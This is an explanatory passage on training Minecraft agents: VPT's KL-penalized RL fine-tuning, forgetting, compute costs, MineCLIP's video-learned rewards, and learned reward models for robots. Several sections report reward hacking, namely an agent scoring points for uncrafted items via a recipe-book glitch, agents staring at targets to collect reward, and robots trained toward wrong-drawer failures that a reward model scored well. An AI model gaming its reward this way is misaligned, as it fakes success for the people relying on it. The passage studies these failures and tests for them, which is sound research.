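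The algorithm also discounts future reward by a factor of 0.999 per action. A reward 1,000 actions away (50 seconds) counts for 37% of its value, and one 10,000 actions away for less than 0.01%. Human players often need more than 10,000 actions to find a diamond after making an iron pickaxe. With this discount, a reward for the diamond pickaxe alone would have had almost no effect on how the agent learned to chop its first tree. Much of the incentive for such early steps came from the points for items made or collected on the way to the pickaxe.

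### The penalty for forgetting

Fine-tuning a pretrained network with RL can erase skills it learned in pretraining, a problem called catastrophic forgetting. Every update changes weights that the whole policy shares, so an agent that is learning to chop trees faster may lose other skills. For example, VPT's network was trained on videos of many people smelting iron. It never smelted iron when it played zero-shot, but it might have had some latent ability to use a furnace once it had ore and fuel. RL would protect that ability only after the agent had earned a reward with it, and by then the ability might be gone.

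To prevent it, Baker and colleagues replaced the entropy bonus with a KL penalty, a training cost that grows as the policy's action probabilities move away from those of a reference policy. (DeepMind's StarCraft agent AlphaStar had used such a penalty earlier.) The reference was a frozen copy of the policy that RL started from. In each situation, with $\pi_0$ for the frozen prior and $\pi_\theta$ for the policy in training, the cost is

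$$\rho\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_0 \,\|\, \pi_\theta) = \rho \sum_a \pi_0(a) \log \frac{\pi_0(a)}{\pi_\theta(a)},$$

where $\rho$ sets how heavily the penalty counts against the reward.

A single decision shows how this trades off against reward. Suppose an agent standing at a furnace can walk on, which earns nothing, or smelt its ore, which earns 1 point. The prior walks on with probability 0.99 and smelts with probability 0.01. If $q$ is the trained policy's probability of smelting and $\rho = 0.2$, training maximizes

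$$q - 0.2\left[0.99 \log \frac{0.99}{1-q} + 0.01 \log \frac{0.01}{q}\right].$$

Setting the derivative to zero gives $q^2 - 0.8q - 0.002 = 0$, so $q \approx 0.80$. With the reward, the agent smelts 80% of the time instead of 1%. It would smelt 100% of the time without the penalty, which preserves some of the prior's tendency to walk on.

The order of the two policies in the formula matters because the first one supplies the weights in the sum. Here that is the prior, so the penalty is high wherever the new policy stops doing something the prior does. If the prior opens its inventory 5% of the time and the new policy never does, the term $0.05 \log(0.05/\pi_\theta)$ grows without limit as $\pi_\theta$ approaches zero. In the reverse order, $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_0)$, an abandoned action would have zero weight and drop out of the sum, and the penalty for giving up the 5% habit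 could be as little as 0.05. The version the team chose suits an agent that will need rare human habits later, because it strongly discourages the agent from ruling any of them out.

The same property would hold the agent back late in training, when some human habits get in its way. A high $\rho$ kept the agent from properly maximizing the reward, but a low one failed to protect its skills, so the team started at 0.2 and multiplied $\rho$ by 0.9995 after each round of training. After about 4,000 rounds it had fallen to about 0.027. In the furnace example, that value would let the agent smelt about 97% of the time.

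The penalty compares the two policies only in situations the agent has reached, because phasic policy gradient learns from the agent's own recent play. If the agent has never had iron ore, the penalty doesn't directly preserve what the policy learned about how people smelt it. If the agent keeps this skill, it is because holding its behavior steady elsewhere also limits how much the shared weights can change.

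### Four runs

The team compared four training runs. The "early-game model" is the policy that had received extra BC on the opening minutes of web videos.

| Starting point | Aid to exploration | What the agent learned to obtain | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random weights | Entropy bonus | Occasional sticks | Near 0 |
| VPT foundation model | KL penalty | Everything up to furnaces and iron ore | About 13 |
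| Early-game model | None | Logs, planks, sticks and crafting tables | At most 4 |
| Early-game model | KL penalty | The whole sequence, with a diamond pickaxe in 2.5% of episodes | About 25 |

The agent that started from random weights never learned to collect logs reliably. It got its few sticks by breaking leaves, which sometimes drop them.

Starting from the foundation model led to a much higher score. The agent scored 13, which is about the reward for getting every item on the list through torches (12 points) and one piece of iron ore (4/3 points). It could make a furnace but didn't learn to smelt with it. Baker and colleagues thought that the foundation model was too unlikely to smelt, even when it had the materials, so there was no smelting for RL to reinforce.

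*AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026), a collection of anecdotes about surprising AI behavior, gives a different account of this run. Jeff Clune, who worked on VPT, is one of its co-authors. If the agent clicked an item in the recipe book and closed the inventory at the right moment, the item appeared in its inventory without being crafted. The item was useless, but the reward function counted it. According to this account, the agent collected points for crafting tables it didn't have, and the researchers suspected that this was the main reason the agent trained with RL from the foundation model failed to learn even what it needed for a pickaxe.

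The glitch is a believable flaw in a reward based on inventory contents, but it can't explain the published run, because that agent obtained iron ore, which players have to mine with a stone pickaxe. Dharna and colleagues may be describing an earlier run, or the glitch may have slowed the agent before it learned to craft properly. They also report that the early-game model didn't exploit the glitch, probably because it had a stronger tendency to craft items the normal way.

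The early-game model did best by a wide margin. It obtained an iron pickaxe in over 80% of episodes, diamonds in almost 20% and a diamond pickaxe in 2.5%. *Interpretability in Action* gives nearly the same figures for the agent that OpenAI released. Before RL, the early-game model could make nothing beyond a crafting table. *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models* reports a later evaluation of 1,000 episodes in which the VPT policies, apparently trained only by imitation, never made a wooden pickaxe.

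The early-game model learned from the same web video as the foundation model, with more emphasis on the beginning of the game. The team cut each early-game video off at five minutes, so these clips can't have contained much smelting or diamond mining. The agent must have learned those skills mostly from the broad pretraining or from RL itself. The extra training on openings probably helped by getting the agent to the iron stage more often, which gave it more chances to practice what came next.

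Reinforcement learning also reversed the ranking of two policies. After BC alone, the policy trained on contractors' house building was clearly better than the early-game model because it made stone tools. In preliminary RL experiments it improved faster at first, but the early-game model overtook it after 800,000 episodes and showed signs of smelting iron. One possible reason is that the contractors built with wood, sand and dirt, so the extra training on house building may have weakened what the network had learned about iron.

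The finished agent had learned to mine in efficient patterns, explore caves, and go back to a crafting table it had placed earlier. It also burned its old wooden pickaxes as furnace fuel once it moved on to iron.

### Did the agent really forget?

The early-game model without the KL penalty stopped improving after about 100,000 episodes, less than a tenth of the way through training. It ended up with the four items it could already make before RL. Baker and colleagues concluded that it had probably forgotten how to make a wooden pickaxe while learning to chop trees.

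That is plausible, but the run differed in other ways too. The penalty had replaced the entropy bonus, and the team doesn't mention restoring the bonus when it removed the penalty. The agent therefore seems to have had no encouragement to explore, and it may have settled for the four rewards it could reliably get. The learning rate was also about seven times lower. At the normal rate the agent didn't even learn to collect logs, so the team tried five rates and kept the best. The run shows that the penalty was very valuable, but not how much of the benefit came from preserving skills, guiding exploration or keeping the updates stable.

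Later experiments in other games give more direct evidence of forgetting. Wołczyk, Cupiał and colleagues (2024), in *Fine-tuning Reinforcement Learning Models is Secretly a Forgetting Mitigation Problem*, distinguish between situations close to the start of a task and those an agent reaches only later. An imitator that makes small mistakes early on rarely reaches the later situations. RL then mostly corrects the early play, and the network gets worse at the rest of the task.

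Wołczyk and colleagues tested this in the dungeon game NetHack with a policy trained to imitate a rule-based program on 115 billion recorded steps. The policy scored about 5,000 points and rarely got past the first level of the dungeon. Ordinary RL fine-tuning made it worse. With a KL penalty in the same direction as VPT's, it scored over 10,000, twice the previous record for a neural network. To test the skills needed later in the game, they also started games deeper in the dungeon, at points the rule-based program had reached. On the fourth level, agents trained with the penalty consistently did better than those trained without it. Agents trained without it also lost the ability to solve a block-pushing puzzle level, which gives no immediate reward.

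The penalty doesn't work everywhere. In Montezuma's Revenge, a game of connected rooms, Wołczyk and colleagues pretrained an agent only on the seventh room and those after it, then had it play from the beginning. This kind of penalty failed completely, because it pulled the agent toward the prior's behavior in rooms that weren't in the prior's training. Regularly retraining the agent on examples from the later rooms worked much better. VPT had an easier task because its videos contained plenty of opening play. The early-game model may also have been such a good starting point because it gave the penalty a better reference for the start of every episode.

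*Do Embodied Agents Dream of Pixelated Sheep* (2023) fine-tuned VPT's house-building model with RL to collect individual items in Minecraft. It too replaced the entropy bonus with a fading KL penalty. The penalty proved important even though the project trained only small added modules and left most of VPT's weights unchanged.

The penalty protected skills only long enough for the agent to use them on the way to the pickaxe. *GROOT* (2023), a paper on an agent that takes gameplay videos as instructions, compared the released versions of VPT and found that the RL version had lost the ability to do most tasks outside diamond mining. The version trained only by BC was better at exploring. One would expect this from a penalty that fades and a reward that covers a single goal. RL turned a weak generalist into a fairly good specialist, so anyone who wanted an agent for another Minecraft task would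 do better to start from the BC version.

### The comparison with human players

Baker and colleagues also asked contractors to make a diamond pickaxe in a new world. The contractors obtained an iron pickaxe in 57% of episodes, diamonds in 15% and the diamond pickaxe in 12%. Based on these rates, Baker and colleagues call the agent "human-level" at making iron pickaxes and mining diamonds.

The agent had 10 minutes and the contractors had 20. A chart in the paper gives the share of contractors who got each item within 10 minutes, so the three percentages are probably 10-minute rates too, though the paper doesn't quite say so. Even then, the comparison favors the agent, because contractors with 20 minutes had no particular reason to get an iron pickaxe in the first 10, while the agent had trained only on 10-minute episodes. The team had also asked the contractors not to look for villages or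 other shortcuts to diamonds, but the agent had no such restriction.

The agent did much worse than the contractors at the last step, making the pickaxe. The contractors' rates imply that about 80% of those who found diamonds in time went on to make it, while the agent did so only about one time in eight. Finding one diamond counts as success at the earlier step, but the pickaxe takes three, along with two sticks and a crafting table. The agent may often have found too few diamonds or run out of time. It also had much less practice at this step than at any other, because it could attempt the pickaxe only in the minority of episodes where it found diamonds.

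OpenAI claimed a human-level success rate for all the items leading up to the diamond pickaxe. That seems fair as a description of how often the agent got them in 10 minutes, but the success rate doesn't measure how quickly the agent learned. In this one run, the agent played the equivalent of more than 26 years without a break.

### What each stage cost

That amount of practice comes from roughly 1.4 million episodes of 12,000 frames each, or 16.8 billion frames. At 20 frames a second, this is about 233,000 hours, more than three times the length of the filtered web video. (The main text of the VPT paper gives a slightly lower figure, about 14 billion frames.)

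| Stage | Hours of play | Hardware | GPU-hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training the IDM | 1,962, seen 20 times | 32 GPUs for 4 days | 3,100 |
| Pretraining the 0.5-billion-parameter policy | 70,000, seen 30 times | 720 GPUs for 9 days | 155,500 |
| BC on early-game video | 3,000, seen twice | 16 GPUs for 2 days | 800 |
| RL | 233,000, newly generated | 80 GPUs and 56,719 CPUs for 6 days | 11,500 |

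RL used about 7% as much GPU time as pretraining, which fits LeCun's picture of RL as the cherry on the cake. But this comparison exaggerates the difference, because the pretraining figure is for the largest network. The network used for RL had about half as many parameters and was trained on half as many passes through the video, so its pretraining probably took roughly a quarter of the computation, or about 40,000 GPU-hours.

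The GPU figures also leave out running Minecraft, which was most of the work of RL. The 56,719 CPUs ran for 144 hours, which is about 8.2 million CPU-hours, or around 35 for every hour of play. Pretraining used video that already existed, but an RL agent has to generate its own experience, and can do so only as fast as the game runs. An environment that was slower than Minecraft or took more resources to run would add to the work of RL but not to that of pretraining.

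### How much the failed baseline proves

The abstract of the VPT paper describes tasks such as the diamond pickaxe as impossible to learn from scratch with RL. The evidence is a single run, and the team doesn't appear to have tried hard to make it succeed. The run used the same learning rate as the fine-tuning runs, $2 \times 10^{-5}$, although a network with random weights may need a very different one. Its entropy bonus came from earlier Minecraft research in which agents had simplified controls. It also had no curriculum of easier tasks and no extra reward for reaching new situations, though researchers often use both in hard-exploration problems. Three members of the team had even helped develop Go-Explore, a well-known method for such problems.

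A better learning rate alone would probably not have made the run succeed, because a random policy is so unlikely to get a log. The result is a convincing comparison of starting points for the same standard algorithm, because the gap between near 0 and 25 points is far too large to be luck. It is much weaker evidence about what RL could do without human data. DreamerV3, a later agent that learned from scratch, did find diamonds, though with easier controls.

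Before VPT, engineers had already made RL much easier by changing the controls. The 2021 winner of MineRL's "intro" track used 20 hand-designed actions and found diamonds about as often as VPT with about a twenty-seventh as many frames of RL, though the winner's episodes were five minutes longer. VPT used a mouse and keyboard, and relied on its human prior instead of hand-designed actions to make sensible behavior likely enough for RL to work on. Such a prior should therefore matter most on tasks where nobody can write a convenient list of actions, provided that there is video of people doing them.

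The web videos taught the agent how people play, but researchers still had to write the reward. They knew the route to a diamond pickaxe and could read the agent's inventory directly from the game, so they chose 15 items to reward and set their values and limits. They based the list on what they thought a human player would need, and some of it turned out to be unnecessary, since the agent rarely placed its torches or burned its coal for smelting. Most of what people do in Minecraft is harder to put in such a list, because a program can check whether a player has a pickaxe but can't easily check whether a pile of blocks is a house.

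## Internet video as a source of reward: MineDojo and MineCLIP

For goals that a program can't easily check, such as building a house, Fan and colleagues wanted a reward that anyone could specify with a sentence. They trained a model called MineCLIP on narrated YouTube videos to score how well a short clip of play matches a description. An agent instructed to "shear a sheep" then received reward when its last few screen images matched those words. The videos didn't include the players' key presses, but MineCLIP didn't need them because it only had to recognize an activity.

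MineCLIP is part of MineDojo, a larger project that also includes a simulator with more than 3,000 tasks and a library of Minecraft material from the web. The team evaluated its learning method on 12 of those tasks and trained MineCLIP on about 1% of the video in the library, so the project's size is a poor guide to what its agents could do.

### The tasks and the library

The simulator extends the MineRL code, gives every task the same observations and controls, and lets agents enter the Nether and the End, two worlds that players usually reach late in the game. Fan and colleagues defined 1,581 "programmatic" tasks, whose success a program can check from the state of the game. In these tasks, the agent has to survive for a number of days, harvest materials, make better tools or fight monsters. The team generated them from templates that vary the terrain, the quantity and the starting items.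 Collecting wool, for example, is much easier for an agent that starts beside a sheep with shears in hand than for one that has to find the sheep and make the shears. The MineRL diamond contest corresponds to a single task in this set.

Another 1,560 tasks are "creative", such as "race by riding a pig", and have no simple test of success. The team wrote 216 of them, human annotators picked 1,042 from YouTube tutorials, and GPT-3 generated 302 from some examples. GPT-3 also generated step-by-step advice for some of the programmatic tasks, but the agents in the experiments never received it.

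The library holds 730,000 narrated videos with 2.2 billion words of transcript, 6,735 pages from the Minecraft wiki, and 340,000 Reddit posts with 6.6 million comments. The team suggested that the wiki's recipes could help an agent plan and that a language model could learn from the Reddit discussions, but it used neither source in its experiments.

MineCLIP also learned from at most about 1% of the library's 33 years of video. Its 640,000 clips would total about 2,800 hours if each were 16 seconds long, as the paper describes them. They actually ran for 8 to 16 seconds, so the true total is lower. VPT's policy learned from at least 25 times as much video.

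### Learning which words go with which clips

To build the training set, the team searched the transcripts for the names of Minecraft creatures, blocks and items. It took a passage of text around each match and paired it with a video clip centered on a moment when the player was speaking those words.

MineCLIP has one network for video and one for text, and each outputs a list of 512 numbers, called an embedding. The video network reads 16 frames spread evenly over the clip, encodes each one separately, and combines the encodings in one of two ways. One version averages the encodings, which ignores their order, while the other uses attention, which can take order into account. Both networks began as copies of OpenAI's CLIP, the image model that VPT used to filter its videos, and the team retrained only their last two layers.

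Training is contrastive, which means that the model learns by telling matching pairs from mismatched ones. Fan and colleagues name the loss, InfoNCE, and Jiang, Yue and colleagues (2023), in *Reinforcement Learning Friendly Vision-Language Model for Minecraft*, write it out. For a batch of $n$ pairs, let $v_i$ be the embedding of clip $i$ and $g_j$ the embedding of text $j$. The loss for clip $i$ is

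$$-\log \frac{\exp(v_i \cdot g_i / T)}{\sum_{j=1}^{n} \exp(v_i \cdot g_j / T)}.$$

The dot product $v_i \cdot g_j$ is large when the two embeddings point the same way, and the temperature $T$ controls how sharply the model distinguishes between scores. The fraction is the probability the model gives the right text among all those in the batch. A second term does the same in reverse, picking the right clip for each text.

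Suppose a batch has three texts, about milking a cow, shearing a sheep and digging a hole. For a clip of someone milking a cow, the scores after division by $T$ are 3, 1 and 0. The model gives the right text a probability of $e^3/(e^3+e^1+e^0) \approx 0.84$, and the loss is 0.17. If the first two scores were swapped, the probability would be 0.11 and the loss 2.2. Training would then raise the score for milking and lower the score for shearing.

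This is closer to a language model's pretraining than VPT's method was. The narration came with the video, so nobody had to label the pairs, and the team didn't need to pay players for recordings. But people who narrate their games often talk about something other than what is on the screen. Jiang and colleagues found that many clips in the library didn't match their transcripts or showed nothing useful about the game.

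### From a score to a reward

During RL, MineCLIP compares the agent's latest 16 frames with the goal sentence and with a set of other sentences. It turns the scores into probabilities, and the reward is

$$r_t = \max\left(P_t - \frac{1}{N},\, 0\right),$$

where $P_t$ is the probability of the goal sentence and $N$ the number of sentences. Subtracting $1/N$ removes what a random guess would earn. *RL-GPT* (2024), a later Minecraft project that used the same formula, compared the goal with 31 other sentences. With $N = 32$, a probability of 0.40 earns a reward of 0.37, and anything below 0.03 earns nothing.

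With $P_t$ alone as the reward, the agent never succeeded at hunting a cow, but with this correction it succeeded 83.5% of the time. For stationary goals, such as a portal, Fan and colleagues found that agents would stare at the object without going closer, so they rewarded the change in probability, $P_t - P_{t-1}$, instead. Ignoring discounting, these changes add up over an episode to the last probability minus the first, so an agent earns nothing by standing still. But this version failed on the animal tasks, lowering success at milking a cow from 64.5% to 7.6%.

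The frames given to MineCLIP during RL also differed from those used to train it. In training, 16 frames covered 8 to 16 seconds. If the agent acts 20 times a second, as in MineRL, its latest 16 frames cover only 0.8 seconds, in which very little happens. This may be one reason the reward depended so heavily on what was in view.

The team trained its agents with proximal policy optimization, which VPT's algorithm also builds on, and added self-imitation. The agent stores its successful episodes, along with others that earned unusually high reward, and trains to imitate them every 100,000 steps. This makes better use of each episode, which matters because MineCLIP has 150 million parameters and takes far longer to run than a hand-written rule. The team also penalized abrupt changes in the policy's action probabilities, because jerky camera movements looked unlike human play and made MineCLIP's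 scores less reliable.

MineDojo therefore used pretraining in almost the opposite way from VPT. It learned the reward from video, and the agent had to find the behavior by trial and error. The agent's policy used MineCLIP's image encoder but was not pretrained to imitate human play. Fan and colleagues called the two methods complementary and suggested fine-tuning VPT with the MineCLIP reward.

### Twelve short tasks

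The tasks in the experiments were far shorter than making a diamond pickaxe. Agents in the animal and monster tasks began with the tool or weapon they needed, and the animals were nearby. At each step, the agent chose one of 89 actions: 81 camera settings in steps of 15 degrees, six movements, "use" and "attack". It had no crafting or inventory actions because none of the tasks required them. VPT's agent chose from thousands of key combinations and had to craft items by hand. MineDojo's agent also received its position, its compass direction and the types of the blocks around it, whereas VPT's agent saw only the screen.

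The team trained one agent for each group of four tasks and ran the training three times. The table shows success rates in percent for the attention version of MineCLIP. The number after ± is the spread across the three runs.

| Task | MineCLIP | Hand-written reward | Success signal only | Original CLIP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Milk cow | 64.5 ± 37.1 | 62.8 ± 40.1 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Hunt cow | 83.5 ± 7.1 | 48.3 ± 35.9 | 0.3 | 0.0 |
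| Shear sheep | 12.1 ± 9.1 | 52.3 ± 33.2 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Hunt sheep | 8.1 ± 4.1 | 41.9 ± 33.0 | 0.3 | 0.0 |
| Fight spider | 80.5 ± 13.0 | 87.5 ± 4.6 | 47.8 | 0.0 |
| Fight zombie | 47.3 ± 10.6 | 49.8 ± 26.9 | 8.8 | 0.0 |
| Fight zombie pigman | 1.6 ± 2.3 | 13.6 ± 9.8 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Fight enderman | 0.0 | 0.3 ± 0.2 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Find Nether portal | 37.4 ± 40.8 | None | None | 26.3 |
| Find ocean | 33.4 ± 45.6 | None | None | 9.9 |
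| Dig hole | 91.6 ± 5.9 | None | None | 0.0 |
| Lay carpet | 97.6 ± 1.9 | None | None | 0.0 |

For the first eight tasks, the agents in the MineCLIP column also received the true success signal from the game, which was used to select the episodes they stored for self-imitation. MineCLIP clearly helped, because agents with the success signal alone almost never milked or hunted a cow. But the team didn't report results for MineCLIP alone on these tasks, so the experiment shows that MineCLIP can guide an agent toward a success that a program detects, not that it can replace the program. On this point, the paper's abstract claims only that the agent needed no hand-designed "dense shaping reward", meaning frequent reward for partial progress.

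Agents guided by the original CLIP never beat the spider, while those that got only the success signal beat it 47.8% of the time. Minecraft's blocky animals look little like real ones, and Fan and colleagues suspected that CLIP's scores misled the agents. Training on Minecraft videos was therefore essential to MineCLIP's success.

The team then trained a single agent for all 12 tasks by having it imitate successful episodes from the earlier training. It did better than the earlier agents on six tasks, worse on four and about the same on two. Its success rate at shearing sheep rose from 12.1% to 73.5%, which suggests that the earlier agents had produced enough good examples but that RL with MineCLIP hadn't taught them to repeat those successes reliably. Its success rate at hunting cows fell from 83.5% to 46.8%.

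This agent could hardly follow instructions for tasks it hadn't practiced. It succeeded at hunting pigs in 1.3% of episodes and at collecting string from spiders in 1.6%. MineCLIP could score the new instructions immediately, but the policy hadn't learned to carry them out. After RL with the MineCLIP reward on each new task, the rates rose to 46.0% and 36.5%. Agents trained from scratch on the same amount of new experience reached 0.0% and 12.5%. As in VPT, earlier training made RL much more effective, though here that training consisted of related tasks in the game.

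### Was it as good as a hand-written reward?

Fan and colleagues concluded that MineCLIP was competitive with the hand-written rewards, which the agent earned by landing hits and, in the animal tasks, by getting closer to the animal. They compared the two columns with a paired t-test and got a p-value of 0.40. If the two rewards were equally good on average, a gap at least this large would appear about 40% of the time. But a test on eight tasks with such varied results could easily miss a real difference, so it doesn't show that the rewards were equally good.

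In the table, MineCLIP averages 37.2% and the hand-written rewards average 44.6%. The 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from about 27 points in favor of the hand-written rewards to 12 points in favor of MineCLIP. The gap is much larger on some individual tasks, with MineCLIP 35 points ahead at hunting cows and 40 points behind at shearing sheep. The hand-written rewards were also not an especially demanding standard. On milking cows they averaged 63% with a spread of 40 points, so some runs learned the task well and at least one mostly failed.

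The creative tasks raise a different problem, since MineCLIP supplied both the reward and the final grade. An agent that had found a way to fool it would have received high marks. To check the grades, the team had people label 100 successful and 100 failed episodes for each task and compared MineCLIP's verdicts with theirs. The attention version had F1 scores between 97.4 and 100 out of 100. (F1 combines the share of claimed successes that are real with the share of real successes that the model finds.)

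That is good evidence that MineCLIP can tell a typical success from a typical failure, but weaker evidence that it can judge an agent trained to raise MineCLIP's score, which may produce failures that look like successes. The simplicity of the tasks reduces this risk, since there seem to be few ways to appear to have dug a hole without digging one. On five more complex activities, which the team tested with YouTube clips, the scores were lower and varied more, from 95.9 for riding a minecart to 63.7 for building a house. If half of the test clips showed house-building, a model that labeled every clip as house-building would have scored 66.7. So MineCLIP could not yet reliably judge goals like building a house, which most needed a learned reward.

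### Agents that stare

Cai, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Open-World Multi-Task Control Through Goal-Aware Representation Learning and Adaptive Horizon Prediction*, trained MineDojo's agent to collect logs, hunt cows and hunt sheep, and it succeeded in 0% to 1% of episodes. They blamed the MineCLIP reward, which didn't consistently rise as the agent approached its target. Their own agent succeeded in 50% to 60% of episodes, but it had the advantage of learning by BC from demonstrations, which were successful episodes they had picked out of VPT's play.

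Ding, Luo and colleagues described the problem more precisely in *CLIP4MC*. MineCLIP gave a similarly high reward whenever the target was visible, so an agent that could already see a cow had little reason to walk toward it. In a later version of the project, Jiang and colleagues reported that agents trained to hunt chickens kept looking at the sky. The cause was probably the mismatched narration in MineCLIP's training data.

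Results with the released MineCLIP model varied widely between projects. Jiang and Lu (2024) reran it in *Visual Grounding for Object-Level Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* to compare it with their own method. The table shows success rates in percent.

| Experiment | Hunt cow | Hunt sheep | Shear sheep |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fan and colleagues | 83.5 | 8.1 | 12.1 |
| Cai and colleagues | 0 to 1 | 0 to 1 | Not tested |
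| Jiang and colleagues | 11.6 | 28.5 | 73.2 |
| Jiang and Lu | 3.8 | 5.3 | Not reported |

These projects differed in the wording of the goal, the length of training and how many tasks an agent learned at once, and any of these could have changed the result. In the fighting tasks, Ding and colleagues reported almost no success with any reward, while the later version of their project reported 57.4% success against zombies and 82.7% against spiders with the original MineCLIP. The success rates in MineDojo's paper therefore apply to particular training setups, and the 83.5% for cows is not a general measure of MineCLIP's quality. The reward did work poorly for hunting across the later experiments. Animals run away when hit, so the agent has to keep closing the distance, and MineCLIP gave it little guidance on how far away the animal was.

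The repairs mostly added that information. Ding and colleagues gave the model a second video encoder that compares frames at different intervals, so that it could recognize movement as well as objects. Jiang and colleagues instead used the size of the target on the screen as a sign of how near it was. While training their model, they sometimes swapped a clip for a random one from the batch if the target looked small, with probability

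$$P_{\text{swap}} = \tfrac{1}{2}\max\left(0,\, 1 - \frac{A}{A_0}\right),$$

where $A$ is the share of the image that the target fills and $A_0$ is a threshold. If the target fills a quarter of the threshold area, the swap happens 37.5% of the time. Since training treats the swapped pair as a mismatch, the model learns to give distant targets lower scores. Together with cleaner training data, this raised success at hunting cows from 11.6% to 39.8%, and at hunting chickens from zero to 26.1%.

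Jiang and Lu went further and stopped using MineCLIP's overall score. They modified the network to mark which parts of the image contained the target, then rewarded the agent for making the marked area large and keeping it near the center of the screen. This "focal" reward raised the success rate for hunting cows from 3.8% to 71.3%. Without the emphasis on the center, an agent with two cows in view could earn reward by keeping both on the screen, and success fell from 67.0% to 14.5%.

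These repairs supply some of the task knowledge that researchers had hoped to get from video. The focal reward encourages the agent to approach an object and face it, whatever verb the instruction contains. This works well for hunting, but Jiang and Lu acknowledge that a task such as building a house has no obvious object to aim at. *RL-GPT* supplemented the MineCLIP reward with the true distance to the target, taken from the simulator.

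*Do Embodied Agents Dream of Pixelated Sheep* used a simpler safeguard when it fine-tuned VPT with MineCLIP. The agent earned MineCLIP reward only when the score reached a new high for the episode, so it couldn't keep collecting reward by staring. A new high of 25 earned only about 0.02 points, compared with 1 point for obtaining the item.

The CLIP4MC project also found that a model's accuracy at matching clips with text is a poor predictor of how well its reward trains agents. In both versions, the model that most often picked the right text for a clip was not the one that trained the best agents. A clip of a distant cow and a clip of a nearby one may fit the same sentence equally well, but an agent learning to hunt needs a reward that distinguishes them.

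### The same problem in robots

By 2026, researchers were using much larger vision-language models, which take both images and text, to compute rewards for robots. These models still made obvious errors. *RoboReward* (2026) reports that Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5, a Google model designed for robots, gave 5 out of 5 to a failed attempt to pull out a drawer and 2 out of 5 to a successful one. In an assembly task in *From Demonstrations to Rewards* (2026), the robot never completed the task, but its reward from such a model kept rising during training because it had learned behavior that the model wrongly scored as success.

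That failure is easy to detect if someone measures real success. Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026) found a less noticeable one in *CriticHack*, where they trained a simulated robot to open the middle drawer of a cabinet using a reward model called Robometer. Success rose by 10.2 percentage points, but wrong-drawer failures also rose, by 10.9 points. When they used the simulator's true success signal instead, success rose by 13.9 points and wrong-drawer failures barely changed. The effect carried over to a physical robot, which opened the wrong drawer in 24.2% of trials after training with Robometer and 10.0% after training with the true signal.

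Their explanation starts from the result that RL with a KL penalty would ideally reach. (The penalty here runs in the opposite direction from VPT's.) If $\pi_0(x)$ is the initial policy's probability of producing episode $x$, and $r(x)$ is the reward, the ideal trained policy satisfies

$$\pi(x) \propto \pi_0(x)\, e^{r(x)/\beta},$$

where $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. When the penalty is strong, any kind of episode becomes more common if its average reward is higher than the average over all episodes. It doesn't have to score higher than success.

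Before training, the robot succeeded in 17.2% of episodes and opened the wrong drawer in 14.1%. Robometer's scores averaged 0.64 for the successes and 0.61 for the wrong-drawer failures. The average for all episodes was 0.32, which implies about 0.18 for the remaining failures. If every episode of a given kind had that kind's average score and $\beta = 0.5$, the formula would raise success to about 30% and wrong-drawer failures to about 23%. The actual rates after training were close to this, at 27% and 25%, even though the formula only approximates what the RL algorithm did.

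The same reasoning would explain the staring in Minecraft. Most of an untrained agent's frames show empty landscape, so frames with a distant cow score above average. Training makes these frames more common whether or not the agent then attacks the cow.

The robot results are also a reason for caution about MineCLIP's high agreement with human labels. Robometer scored a success above a failure in 85% of comparisons, but it did little better than chance when the failure involved the wrong drawer. Its overall accuracy was higher because most failures were easy to recognize. A test of a learned reward should therefore include the near misses that an agent is likely to produce.

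Luo and colleagues turned this into a check to run before training. Researchers let the initial policy act, label the outcomes and see whether wrong-object failures score higher than the episodes they would replace. The check was correct in all nine of their studies, and they made seven of those predictions before training. They also corrected the reward in a simulator. After each episode, they moved every object back to its original place unless the instruction mentioned it, then rendered the images again and scored them with Robometer. In a block-stacking task, training with the ordinary reward raised wrong-object failures from 20% to 69%. With the corrected reward, these failures disappeared and success rose from 19% to 82%.

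This correction requires a simulator that can move the objects back. For robots trained outside a simulator, the team suggests that people label videos of the initial policy, watching a few hundred episodes instead of the 5,040 in a full training run. Researchers could use the labels to tell whether a reward was likely to encourage the wrong behavior, but they would still have to find a better reward.

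## From predicting human play to pursuing a goal

VPT first learned to predict human play, and RL then trained it to earn reward. An accurate predictor walks past diamonds as often as people do, which is a failure if the goal is to collect them. Using such a system for a task therefore requires directing it toward some kind of goal, and researchers tried several ways of doing this in Minecraft.

### Predictors and agents

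In *Discovering Agents*, Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022) proposed a definition that helps distinguish predicting human play from pursuing a goal. Roughly, an agent is a system that would change its policy if its actions affected the world differently.

Suppose we changed the copy of Minecraft that the network plays so that a single punch at a tree's leaves produced a log. If we repeated VPT's RL in this copy, the policy would probably learn to punch leaves, because that would now be the quickest way to earn the reward. Repeating the pretraining would produce the same foundation model as before, since its videos come from the ordinary game and the model never acts while it learns. By this test, the foundation model is a predictor, while its RL-tuned version and the policies trained with MineCLIP's reward are agents. The game has to be changed before training, because all of these policies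 stop learning once their weights are fixed.

The foundation model is a hard case, though, because the people it imitates had goals. In front of a tree, it holds down the attack button until the log breaks, and a spectator would say it wanted wood. To predict players well, it has to infer what they are trying to do. If leaves became a better source of wood in everyone's game, players would start punching leaves, and a model trained on their new videos would do the same. The model's apparent goals therefore come from the players, and it can adapt to a change only after they have.

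The RL-tuned agent doesn't purely pursue a goal either. For *Interpretability in Action*, Jucys and colleagues gave it an iron pickaxe and placed it in front of a tree and a block of diamond ore. Mining the diamond would have earned about 20 times as much reward as a log. The agent chose the tree on the first try and the diamond on the second. In another test, they gave it enough logs for a crafting table at the start. It opened its inventory, picked up the logs, dropped them and went to look for trees. They needed more than 500 further episodes to see this again, and in most episodes the agent used the logs for crafting and carried on. Jucys and colleagues present these results as anecdotes, but they fit an agent that learned the steps to the pickaxe partly as a fixed routine.

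### Steering with captions

RL gave VPT one goal, and a different goal would have required a new reward and another long training run. Baker and colleagues could have trained one agent on several tasks by adding an input indicating the current task, but they would have had to choose the tasks in advance. They tried using the players' commentary instead, since players often say what they are about to do.

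About 17,000 hours of the web video had captions. The team cut it into 30-second pieces and collected the words spoken in each, plus the caption lines just before and after. An OpenAI text model turned the words into an embedding, which the team fed into the policy along with the images during four more passes of BC. The policy was still a predictor, but it now predicted what a player would do around the time of saying those words.

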